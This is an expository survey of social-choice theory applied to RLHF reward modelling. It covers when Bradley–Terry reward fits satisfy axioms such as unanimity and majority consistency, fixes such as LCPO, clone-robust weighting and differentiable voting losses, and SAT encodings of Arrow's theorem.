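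In a cycle of three, the probability of each response is proportional to the payoff margin between the other two. A's probability therefore depends on the vote between B and C, and C's depends on the vote between A and B. Both votes are seven to three, so A and C have the same probability under any payoff, although four annotators rank A first and only three rank C first. B's probability varies with the payoff. The original payoff gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the log-odds payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), gives (0.40, 0.19, 0.40).

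Shi and colleagues prove a more general impossibility for preference matching, which requires a policy to equal a target that reflects the full diversity of people's preferences. No smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to that target, even if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The obstacle in the running example is the game rather than the data, since Kim and colleagues' rule recovers (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) from the same pairwise percentages without computing an equilibrium.

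## Which axioms does standard reward-model training satisfy?

A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) justifies Kim and colleagues' use of the Borda rule to represent RLHF. The theorem applies if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the reward model can assign any reward to each response. But most reward models calculate rewards from features of the responses, which limits the rewards they can assign. With that limit, the trained model can contradict even a preference that every annotator shares.

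### Why the fit follows the Borda order

At the best-fitting rewards, no small change to any one of them improves the fit. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that this condition requires, for each response i,

Σ_j P(i over j) = Σ_j σ(r(i) − r(j)),

where P(i over j) is the share of annotators who prefer i to j, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. Both sums cover all the other responses. The left side is the response's Borda points divided by the number of annotators, and the right side is what the model predicts for the same total.

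If response i has a higher reward than response j, the model gives i a better chance than j of beating any other response, and a better than even chance of beating j. The right side is then larger for i than for j, so the left side must be too. One response therefore gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has more Borda points.

In the running example, the totals are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, and the fitted rewards are about 0.13, 0 and −0.13.

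| Pair | Annotators who agree | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The model gets A's total right by underestimating its support against B and overestimating its support against C. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes a small penalty on large rewards, because rewards can otherwise grow without limit when annotators agree.

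The theorem applies to anything that affects the annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. In one of their examples, most users of a college admissions assistant are from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, while a minority depend on that information. Suppose 80% prefer to leave the grant out by one unit of utility, and 20% prefer to include it by 20 units. Including it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but if these are the only two responses, the model learns only that 80% prefer the answer without it.

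### Axioms that hold for unrestricted rewards

Unanimity follows from the Borda order. If everyone prefers x to y, then everyone who prefers y to a third response also prefers x to it. So x gets at least as many points as y against every third response, and more points than y when the two are compared directly.

Independence fails because the Borda rule violates it. When the four annotators who ranked A, B, C switch to B, A, C, the fitted rewards become about −0.43 for A, 0.57 for B and −0.14 for C. The predicted share who prefer A to C falls from 57% to 43%, although the actual share is 40% both before and after the switch.

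Standard reward-model training also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the aggregate to reproduce the majority preferences whenever they form a ranking. The axiom doesn't apply to the running example, where the majority preferences form a cycle. But in the earlier profile, where six annotators rank C, A, B and four rank A, B, C, the majority ranking is C, A, B. The fitted rewards are 0.62 for A, 0.31 for C and −0.93 for B, so the fit ranks A first instead of C.

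Even so, the fit does well when graded by the lowest quota it meets. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers x to y, and there are m responses. Each of these annotators gives x a lead of at least one Borda point, and each of the others gives y a lead of at most m − 1 points. So x comes out ahead whenever

q > (1 − q)(m − 1), or equivalently q > (m − 1)/m.

This is the same limit that rules out majority cycles, so no ranking rule can guarantee a lower quota for annotator pools of every size.

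### When rewards depend on features

A typical reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a weighted sum of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, hold the embedding fixed and study the weights. In their model, called linear social choice, each annotator also has personal weights for the features, as in Dai and Fleisig's model. Even if each annotator's ranking comes from some set of weights, there may be no set of weights that produces the Borda ranking.

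When three responses are described by two features and don't lie on a straight line, the restriction makes no difference, because suitable weights can produce any gaps between the rewards. With more responses, some combinations of gaps are impossible, so the fit is usually approximate.

Ge and colleagues prove that a broad class of training losses violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency when rewards are linear. The class includes every loss that meets three conditions: it never decreases as the model's error grows, it is convex (each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the last), and it allows the model to do better than giving every response the same reward. The Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss both meet these conditions.

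A version of their construction with ten annotators shows how this happens. Suppose the two features are detail and accuracy. Seven annotators value both equally, while the other three want less detail and don't care about accuracy. They compare three responses, X, Y and Z, and a near-copy of each. Each copy has 0.01 units less detail than its original, and the copy of Z, called Z′, also has 0.02 units more accuracy.

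| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Score for the seven | Score for the three | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.15 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.59 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

All ten annotators prefer Z′ to Z, but the fitted model gives Z′ the lower reward. The annotators split seven to three on every other pair, and evenly spaced rewards for X, Y and Z fit those splits best. Detail is evenly spaced across these three, so the model puts a weight of about 0.56 on detail and only 0.02 on accuracy. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the seven annotators share a ranking and form a majority on every pair.

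Ge and colleagues' original construction contains a small error. Z′ gains less in accuracy than it loses in detail, so the equal weights they list for the larger group would make that group prefer Z. Giving accuracy more weight in that group corrects the error, so the theorem still holds.

A linear model applies the same weights to every response, so the gap of 0.005 between two near-copies can be much larger between responses that differ more. Whenever one response has one unit less detail and two units more accuracy than another, all ten annotators prefer it, but the model gives it a reward 0.52 lower and predicts that only 37% of people would choose it.

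### A rule that keeps both axioms

An obvious fix is to train on the majority's choice for each pair instead of every annotator's choice. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. They prove that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can satisfy unanimity. Their proof uses majorities that form a ranking that no set of weights can produce. The rule must then go against at least one majority, and the directions alone don't show which majorities are unanimous.

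Their alternative also uses the unanimous preferences. It builds on the Copeland rule, which scores each response by the number of others it beats in majority votes. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality (LCPO) fills the ranking from the top:

1. Consider only weights that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Among the responses that such weights can put first, choose the one with the highest Copeland score.
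3. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

Suitable weights always exist, because each annotator's own weights agree with every unanimous preference. In the example, LCPO ranks X and its copy first, then Y and its copy, then Z′, then Z.

LCPO satisfies unanimity, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency when some set of weights can produce the majority ranking. It also satisfies majority consistency, which means that a response most annotators rank first comes first. Finally, it satisfies winner monotonicity, which means that moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose.

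The rule checks whether a response can take a given position by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. With m responses, it solves at most m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, or 5,050 for 100 responses. Collecting the data may be harder, because the developer has to know which response the majority prefers in every pair and whether anyone disagrees. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample, or fitting weights for each annotator and using them to fill in that annotator's ranking.

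LCPO also violates separability, which roughly requires that two groups with the same collective ranking keep it when they merge. Restricting the Kemeny rule to rankings that some weights can produce preserves separability but violates unanimity, and adding unanimity as a constraint makes the rule violate separability. LCPO also determines only an order, which is a drawback for developers because many different rewards produce the same order and reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

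### Why a unanimous preference can lose

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, find that the violation can occur with few responses and no disagreement if the size of the weights is limited. Their smallest example has one annotator and three responses.

Suppose the annotator values accuracy twice as much as detail. Compared with response Q, response P has one more unit of detail, while response R has 0.01 units less detail and 0.01 units more accuracy. The annotator therefore ranks P first, R second and Q third. The squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1.

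To rank R above Q, the model must put more weight on accuracy than on detail. But both comparisons involving P depend almost entirely on detail, and their loss falls as the weight on detail rises. Weights that get all three comparisons right have a total Bradley–Terry loss of at least 1.49. Putting nearly all the weight on detail lowers the loss to 1.32, so training selects those weights, and the model ranks Q above R even though the only annotator preferred R.

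Without the limit, the developer could multiply the annotator's own weights by a large number, which would get every comparison right and bring the loss close to zero. Standard training sets no such limit, but disagreement has a similar effect. When seven annotators prefer X to Y and three prefer Y to X, widening the reward gap in X's favor lowers the loss on seven comparisons but raises it on the other three. The pair's total loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85 and grows without bound as the gap widens further. Disputed pairs in enough different directions therefore keep all the weights from becoming very large.

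Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a budget. Comparisons that occur often, or between responses that are far apart, affect the loss most, so they have the most influence on how the budget is used. Z and Z′ are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. If the developer in the ten-annotator example collected nine times as many comparisons of Z and Z′ as of any other pair, the fit would match the unanimous preference.

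Hollender and Kraiczy are especially interested in constitutional AI, where each written principle serves as an annotator. A thousand people seldom all agree about a pair of responses, so unanimity rarely constrains the result. With three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, full agreement is much more common. If unanimity is violated, a response can be worse by every principle and still get a higher reward.

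### Richer reward functions

Hollender and Kraiczy first prove that the problem persists when the reward function is a polynomial, which is more flexible because it can include squares and products of features as well as the features themselves. For any fixed degree d, some set of responses and annotators makes the fit violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The example needs only two features, three annotators and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 responses for degree two and 112 for degree ten.

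Two of the annotators care only about the first feature, and the third cares only about the second. Along the list of responses, the first feature rises while the second falls about twice as fast, so the annotators disagree about nearly every pair. The proof starts with two responses at the same point and finds the rewards that would fit best if the model could choose them freely. It then positions the other responses so that the negative of the sum of the two features is the only polynomial of degree d that gives exactly those rewards.

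Finally, it moves one of the two coinciding responses up slightly on both features. All three annotators now prefer that response to the other one. If the move is small enough, the best polynomial barely changes and still falls as either feature rises. The response that everyone prefers therefore gets the lower reward.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every width of two or more, unanimity can fail under some limit on the size of the network's parameters. Their construction uses 27 responses for a width of two and 1,683 for a width of ten. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three annotators share a ranking that the fitted network contradicts.

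In both results, the adversary knows the size of the reward function and can choose enough responses to force a violation. Neither result shows how often violations occur in actual datasets. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers (the architecture behind language models), but they haven't proved it. The size of the representation matters because a network that can fit each response's reward separately falls under the unrestricted case.

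### Changing the comparisons instead

If frequent and long comparisons have too much influence, the developer can try to balance the data. Hollender and Kraiczy analyse an idealised dataset for linear rewards. The difference between the two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. The dataset covers all directions uniformly, and every comparison has the same length. They prove that the fitted reward then satisfies unanimity, even on pairs that no annotator compared, provided that at least two annotators have different directions of preference.

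The reason is that, in such a dataset, an annotator's share of the loss depends only on the overall size of the model's weights and their angle to the annotator's weights. If the model contradicts a unanimous preference, we can rotate its weights to reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. This lowers every annotator's share of the loss, so the original weights can't have been optimal.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, the same symmetry tells us where the fitted weights point. We scale each annotator's weights to length one and take the average. For the seven annotators who value detail and accuracy equally and the three who want less detail, this gives

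0.7 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) ≈ (0.19, 0.49).

Accuracy now gets about two and a half times as much weight as detail, so Z′ beats Z. If all the annotators prefer one response to another, it must also score higher under their average weights.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails. Suppose one response has three units more detail than another and two units less accuracy. The seven annotators prefer the first response, but it scores lower under the averaged weights. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the axiom fails in this setting for every strictly convex loss that meets their other conditions.

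They also question whether the axiom is desirable here. If 51% of annotators want one direction and 49% want another, it requires the model to follow the 51% exactly, and to switch completely if two in every hundred annotators change sides. A compromise between the two directions may be better. But averaging can let one annotator with a strong preference on a pair outweigh nine with weak ones, so in general it doesn't guarantee that any majority short of 100% will prevail.

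Standard reward-model training can violate unanimity even when the comparisons' directions are uniform, if their lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with two groups of annotators who want nearly opposite things and comparisons that are slightly longer in some directions than in others. A developer can correct the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. Correcting uneven directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet know how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

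### One annotator per comparison

All these results use every annotator's view of each pair. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers usually pay only one person to label each comparison, and that this explains why RLHF works well despite its theoretical failures. They return to unrestricted rewards and assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt, though different annotators may label different pairs.

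Every recorded share is then 0 or 100%, so a response's Borda total is the number of comparisons it wins. If the labels form a ranking of m responses, the first wins m − 1 comparisons, the second m − 2, and so on, so the fit reproduces the ranking and satisfies pairwise majority consistency. A Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons, so the fit always ranks it first.

However, each "majority" is now a single person. In the earlier profile, six annotators rank C, A, B and four rank A, B, C, so C is the Condorcet winner among all ten. If the developer draws an annotator at random for each pair, C comes first only when both of its comparisons go to members of the larger group, which happens 36% of the time. A comes first 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get equal rewards.

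Xiao and colleagues also quote OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describing labellers who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. If only one person ranks the responses to each prompt, the labels can't form a cycle, and the fit satisfies the majority axioms perfectly by copying that person's ranking. This makes that person a dictator for that prompt.

Unanimity can fail when different annotators label different pairs. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the labels form a cycle, so the rewards are equal even though the only label on each pair favours one side. A more serious failure can occur when every annotator has a consistent ranking. Suppose all ten annotators in the running example place a fourth response, D, immediately below A. The developer might ask people who prefer D to B, D to C, B to A and C to A. D then wins two comparisons and A wins only one, so D gets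 the higher reward although everyone prefers A to D. If the developer draws annotators at random for each pair, D gets the higher reward about 5% of the time and ties with A another 25% of the time.

When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose training on the majority's choice. With unrestricted rewards, this reproduces the Copeland order and satisfies unanimity, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. In the running example, each response wins one majority vote, so all three get the same reward.

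### Does the fit preserve the distribution of preferences?

We can also treat the fitted rewards as a lottery by making each response's probability proportional to exp(r). Xiao and colleagues propose three axioms for such lotteries:

- Preference matching: if some lottery reproduces the annotators' split on every pair, the rule returns it. For example, if 60% prefer one of two responses, that response gets a probability of 60%.
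- Preference equivalence: responses in symmetrical positions in the profile get equal probabilities.
- Group preference matching: we divide the annotators into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley–Terry model, find the matching lottery for each group, and average the lotteries by group size.

Standard reward fitting satisfies preference matching and preference equivalence, but not group preference matching. If each annotator forms a separate group, group preference matching requires a lottery that chooses each response with probability equal to the share of annotators who rank it first. Kim and colleagues' proportionality axiom has the same target. In the running example, the required probabilities are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the fitted rewards give about (0.38, 0.33, 0.29). The two lotteries are close in this example but need not be in general.

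Xiao and colleagues hope that future methods will satisfy all three axioms. However, different valid divisions into groups can lead to different lotteries, contrary to their claimed proof. Suppose half the annotators rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model with equal rewards fits the whole population, and the matching lottery gives each response one third. If we treat the two halves as separate groups, the lottery gives A and C one half each and B nothing. Preference matching requires the one-third lottery, and matching the annotators' first choices requires the one-half lottery, so no rule can do both.

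Axioms that hold for the fitted rewards may not hold for the final policy. Xiao and colleagues note that standard RLHF also penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, so the policy's probabilities generally aren't proportional to exp(r).

The table shows which settings guarantee the two main axioms. "Unrestricted" means that the model can give each response any reward.

| Rewards | Comparisons or rule | Unanimity | Pairwise majority consistency |
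|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Every annotator, all pairs equally often | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted | One annotator per pair | No | Only for the recorded labels |
| Unrestricted | Majority's choice on each pair | Yes | Yes |
| Linear | Every annotator, all pairs equally often | No | No |
| Linear | Majority's choice on each pair | No | Yes, if some weights produce the majority ranking |
| Linear | LCPO | Yes | Yes, if some weights produce the majority ranking |
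| Linear | Uniform directions, equal lengths | Yes, including for unseen pairs | No |
| Linear | Uniform directions, unequal lengths | No | No |
| Polynomial of fixed degree | Every annotator, all pairs equally often | No | No |
| One-hidden-layer ReLU network, fixed width and bounded parameters | Every annotator, all pairs equally often | No | No |

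## Which choices in the training pipeline change the grades?

A developer can change the features that describe each response, the loss the fit minimises, and the weight each response gets. Each choice affects different axioms. The evidence is mostly theorems and simulations, and only the work on features includes a test on human preferences.

### Richer features

Poor features can make an axiom impossible to satisfy. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a single feature x describes four responses, with values 0, 1, 1.5 and 2. Majorities prefer the response at 1.5 to each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a linear reward either rises or falls with x, so it can only rank the response at 0 or the one at 2 first. Adding x² as a second feature allows the reward 3x − x², which ranks the Condorcet winner first.

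Richer features also have a cost, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A reward model must give the same reward to any two responses with the same features, so the features determine which disagreements it can see. For a pair of responses, let p be the share of choices that favour the first. Let p̃ be the average of that share over all the pairs that the features can't tell apart from this one, and let q be the share that the fitted rewards predict. The excess loss measures how much worse the reward model predicts choices than a model that knows every share exactly. Dong and colleagues prove that

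excess loss = average of D(p ‖ p̃) + average of D(p̃ ‖ q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two shares are equal and grows as they move apart. They call the first term the embedding loss and the second the agreement cost. The equation is exact for any reward calculated from the features, and a similar one holds for DPO.

Their example has three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of choices favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A model that uses only the first feature gives the first and third responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them when the actual split is one to two. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but it still can't match all three splits. To match a share p, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap equal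 to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds around this cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the reward gaps around any cycle add up to zero.

In the running example, the log-odds are 0.847 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A. They add up to 2.10, so a model that can tell the three responses apart always has some agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any δ between 0 and 1/2,

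excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P, where ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The term e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃, so it measures how much information the features discard. P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, with each cycle weighted by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its pairs. The bound assumes the rewards never predict a more lopsided split than p̃.

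When each set of features includes the previous one, adding features can't increase e. Dong and colleagues prove that P stays above a floor that can't fall as features are added, but not that P itself always rises. The bound can also be loose. If the model can tell A, B and C apart in the running example, δ = 0.1 gives a floor of about a tenth of the actual excess loss.

### Can features be too rich?

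Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal. We can check this on the running example by fitting the best rewards for three sets of features. The table shows the total loss over the three pairs.

| What the features distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.185 | 0 | 0.185 |
| C from the other two | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |
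| All three responses | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

The agreement cost rises as expected, but the total still falls. In general, the best possible loss can't rise if each set of features includes the previous one, because a model with more features can still produce the same rewards as before. With limited data, a richer model may predict new comparisons less accurately, but this is due to overfitting, not cycles.

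Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on simulated preferences and three human datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi (Sushi), and judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). For the human data, they used pretrained sentence encoders to turn the items into features. They then fitted one reward to each group of items that the features did not distinguish. In all the datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

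The human data therefore support the claim about the two terms. But when the features are nested, as in the simulation, the best-fitting rewards can't produce a minimum in the middle. Incomplete optimisation might explain such a minimum. The DPO tests kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group instead of refitting them, so the total loss could rise.

A reward model can have a low agreement cost and still be unfair. If its features don't distinguish between any responses, the agreement cost is zero, but the rewards ignore the annotators. Coarse features hide a cycle without changing what anyone prefers. Richer features can restore unanimity, which holds once the model can give each response any reward, but they also expose more cycles.

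Developers often train the features and the rewards together, and Dong and colleagues ask whether this finds a good balance. In their model, each round fits the rewards and then shifts the data towards responses with high rewards. They prove that this process is not guaranteed to reduce either the embedding error or the frequency of cycles. It can settle only when all the responses in the data have the same reward. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

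### Changing the loss

A developer can keep the features and replace the Bradley–Terry loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two losses intended to imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Both are smooth, so developers can use them with ordinary gradient-based training.

Let Δ be the reward of the first response in a comparison minus that of the second, and let y be +1 if the annotator picks the first and −1 otherwise. The Soft Kemeny loss is

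σ(−yΔ/τ),

where σ is the logistic function and τ controls the smoothing. At τ = 1, a pair in the wrong order by a gap of 1 costs 0.73, and a pair in the right order by the same gap costs 0.27. At τ = 0.1, the costs are almost exactly 1 and 0, so the total loss is close to the count of disagreements that the Kemeny rule minimises. An and colleagues prove that as τ approaches zero, the best-fitting rewards approach a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest equivalent that the model can represent.

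A count of disagreements is hard to optimize with gradient-based training because it changes only when two responses swap places, so small adjustments to the rewards usually have no effect on it. At τ = 0.1, the slope of the Soft Kemeny loss for a pair ranked in the wrong order with a reward gap of 1 is about 430 times smaller than at τ = 1, so pairs that the model gets badly wrong have almost no influence on training. The loss also isn't convex, so training can get stuck at a poor ranking. The theorem covers only the best possible rewards, and An and colleagues don't claim that training will find them.

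Smoothing matters only if something else limits the size of the rewards. If we double both τ and every reward, the loss stays the same, so a model with unlimited rewards can undo any amount of smoothing. In practice, weight decay or stopping training early may impose such a limit.

The Soft Copeland loss is meant to ignore the margins of majority votes, as the Copeland rule does. It is

−y × tanh(β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)Δ².

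The tanh function levels off as its input grows, so widening a gap adds little once the order is clear. The parameter β controls how quickly the function levels off. The last term, with weight λ, keeps the rewards finite.

Neither of the two proofs for this loss shows that a model trained on many pairs reproduces the Copeland ranking, as the loss's name suggests it would. The first shows that, for a single pair in isolation, the reward gap that minimises the loss favours the majority's choice, which is also true of the Bradley–Terry loss. The second takes a reward model as given and shows that a smoothed score for each response approaches the number of responses the model ranks below it.

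The value of λ can change which rule the loss resembles. When λ is large, the rewards stay close together, where the tanh term is nearly linear, and the fit follows the Borda order. When λ is small, the rewards spread out until the tanh term levels off for nearly every pair, so the loss counts disagreements, much like the Kemeny rule.

In the earlier profile, six annotators rank C, A, B and four rank A, B, C. With τ = 1 and β = 4, the best rewards put A first if λ is 1, as Borda does, but C first if λ is 0.1, as Kemeny does. On the running profile, the Copeland rule returns a three-way tie, but this tie never minimises the Soft Copeland loss, because raising A's reward slightly above the others lowers the loss. A developer who wants the Copeland order can get it more directly by training on the majority's choice for each pair, as Xiao and colleagues propose.

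An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. When they mixed groups with different preferences, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner if there was one, while the Bradley–Terry fit often missed it. The Bradley–Terry fit was also far from the Kemeny ranking when the preferences had a clear order. This is surprising because the Borda and Kemeny rankings should be the same if the share preferring one alternative to another depends only on their difference in utility. Sampling noise or incomplete training may explain part of the gap.

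Their comparison of axioms lists both Bradley–Terry and Kemeny fits as satisfying unanimity, which is correct for unrestricted rewards but not for the linear rewards that Ge and colleagues studied. It also lists Soft Kemeny as always choosing a Condorcet winner but sometimes rejecting a response that most annotators rank first. These two entries can't both be right, because a response that most annotators rank first is always a Condorcet winner.

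### Adding an axiom as a penalty

Another option is to keep the usual loss and add a penalty for violating an axiom. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review this approach and warn that these soft constraints may fail silently. Their main examples are auctions designed by neural networks. Training penalises the gain bidders could make by lying, estimated by searching for profitable lies. If the search is too weak, it finds little or no gain during training even though bidders can still profit by lying.

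A penalty for violating unanimity could have a similar problem. In the earlier example of linear rewards, a penalty proportional to the gap of 0.005 between Z and Z′ would be almost zero, although the same weights contradict a unanimous preference by 0.52 on another pair. If the training data contained only the first pair, the developer would get little warning of the larger violation.

### Near-duplicate responses

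The developer's choice of responses also affects the result. Language models often generate several versions of the same answer, and a Bradley–Terry fit treats each version as a separate opponent. Like the Borda rule, the fit then favours the responses that do best against the duplicated answer.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show this with the same three camps as in the running example, except that annotators sometimes choose the response they like less. With one version of each response, A has the highest reward. Adding a copy of C puts B above A.

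The ten annotators produce the same reversal without any noise. If everyone is indifferent between copies, adding a second version of C raises B's average number of wins from 1.0 to 1.7, but A's only from 1.1 to 1.5. This is because 70% prefer B to C, while only 40% prefer A to C. The fitted rewards become about 0 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.10 for C. With four versions of A and one each of B and C, C comes first. So a developer can put any of the three responses first by choosing which to duplicate, without changing anybody's preferences.

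Procaccia and colleagues propose a continuity axiom that rules this out, called robustness to approximate clones. For any set of responses and any tolerance δ above zero, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no reward by more than δ. The new response's reward must also be within δ of its neighbour's. The axiom applies only when the data match the population's true shares, because otherwise the added comparisons might provide new information.

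The axiom requires much less than independence, because it covers only additions that are almost identical to something already in the set. But it requires all the rewards to stay nearly the same, whereas voting theory usually requires only that the winner stay the same. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting violates the axiom. Merging identical responses before training would deal with exact copies, but merging everything within some fixed distance wouldn't satisfy the axiom, because a response just outside the cut-off would still count in full.

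They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. When fitting, they multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses. For example, suppose the space is a square and three responses lie at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth response at (0.9, 1), its weight is 0.395 and the weight of its neighbour at (1, 1) falls to 0.025. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

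Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if similar responses have similar value to every annotator. The fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda count, in which beating a response counts in proportion to that response's weight. If the responses are evenly spread, the weights are equal and the weighted fit is the same as the standard one, so the Borda rule's other failures remain.

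Weighting also changes how large a majority must be to prevail. If x and y have weights w(x) and w(y), a calculation like the earlier one for the Borda rule shows that x is sure to finish above y when the share who prefer it exceeds

1 − (w(x) + w(y))/2.

Suppose A and B each have a weight of 1/3, and ten near-copies of C share the remaining third. The table shows, with and without weights, the majority that guarantees each result.

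| Pair | Standard fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| A and one copy of C | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| Two copies of C | 91.7% | 96.7% |

Weighting improves the guarantee for responses that differ and worsens it for near-copies. This trade is probably good when the copies are interchangeable. But a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of a response, and the distance between two texts' features may not reflect the reversal. A developer who gives such responses low weights makes it harder for annotators to separate a good answer from a bad one.

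Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards in both cases. No people took part, and the test can't show how often duplicates cause problems in actual training data. The result also depends on what counts as the space of possible responses. The researchers used a cube in the space of text features and found similar results with other choices.

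No choice of loss or weights can recover information that the comparisons don't contain. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always estimate a population's average rewards, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose everyone in one population values B above A by 0.69. In another, half the people value B above A by 6.91, and the rest value A above B by 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A a third of the time in both populations, although B's average lead is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second.

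### Combining the choices

Changing the loss doesn't protect against duplicates. The table shows the running example with three copies of C, assuming that the rewards are unrestricted and everyone is indifferent between the copies. In the last column, each copy has a third of C's original weight.

| Training | One version of C | Three versions of C | Three versions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss, every annotator | A, B, C | B, then A and C tied | A, B, C |
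| Bradley–Terry loss, majority's choice on each pair | All tied | B, C, A | All tied |
| Soft Kemeny loss, little smoothing | A, B, C | B, C, A | A, B, C |

All three methods put B first once there are three versions of C, and the weights undo the change in each case. Procaccia and colleagues' theorem covers only the method in the first row, so it has yet to be proved that the other two are robust to approximate copies.

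None of these works traces a whole frontier between the axioms. Dong and colleagues come closest by plotting two parts of a loss as the features get richer, but neither part is a grade for unanimity or independence. An and colleagues vary the smoothing and record how closely the results match particular voting rules, while Procaccia and colleagues compare only the standard and weighted fits. Kim and colleagues' softmax parameter trades win rate against proportionality, but only within one family of policies. Hollender and Kraiczy's unanimity result depends on uniform comparison data, and near-duplicates could easily make that data non-uniform. A developer who wants both unanimity and robustness to duplicates would therefore have to adjust the comparisons and the weights together, which none of these works tests.

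## How can one compute which combinations of properties are possible?

A computer can also establish limits like the ones above. With a fixed number of annotators and responses, only finitely many rules return a ranking, so in principle we could test each rule against each axiom. But two annotators who rank three responses can produce 36 profiles, and a rule assigns one of six rankings to each. That gives 6^36, or about 10^28, rules even without ties. Researchers therefore translate the axioms into logic and use a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false to variables meets every condition in a list.

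### Encoding Arrow's theorem

One compact encoding uses three variables for each profile P. AB(P) is true if the rule ranks A above B on that profile, BC(P) if it ranks B above C, and CA(P) if it ranks C above A. The 36 profiles need 108 variables. Each condition is a clause, a list of statements at least one of which must be true.

Suppose that in profile P the first annotator ranks A, B, C and the second ranks B, C, A. In profile Q, the first ranks A, C, B and the second ranks C, B, A.

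| Condition | Example of a clause | Clauses needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output is a ranking | not AB(P), or not BC(P), or not CA(P) | 72 |
| Unanimity | BC(P) | 54 |
| Independence | not AB(P), or AB(Q) | 864 |
| Non-dictatorship | not AB(P), or not BC(P), or CA(P), or … | 2 |

The first clause excludes a cycle. The second requires B above C because both annotators prefer B. The third requires a rule that ranks A above B on P to do the same on Q, because the annotators split the same way over A and B on both profiles. The last clause covers all 36 profiles and requires the rule to disagree with the first annotator at least once.

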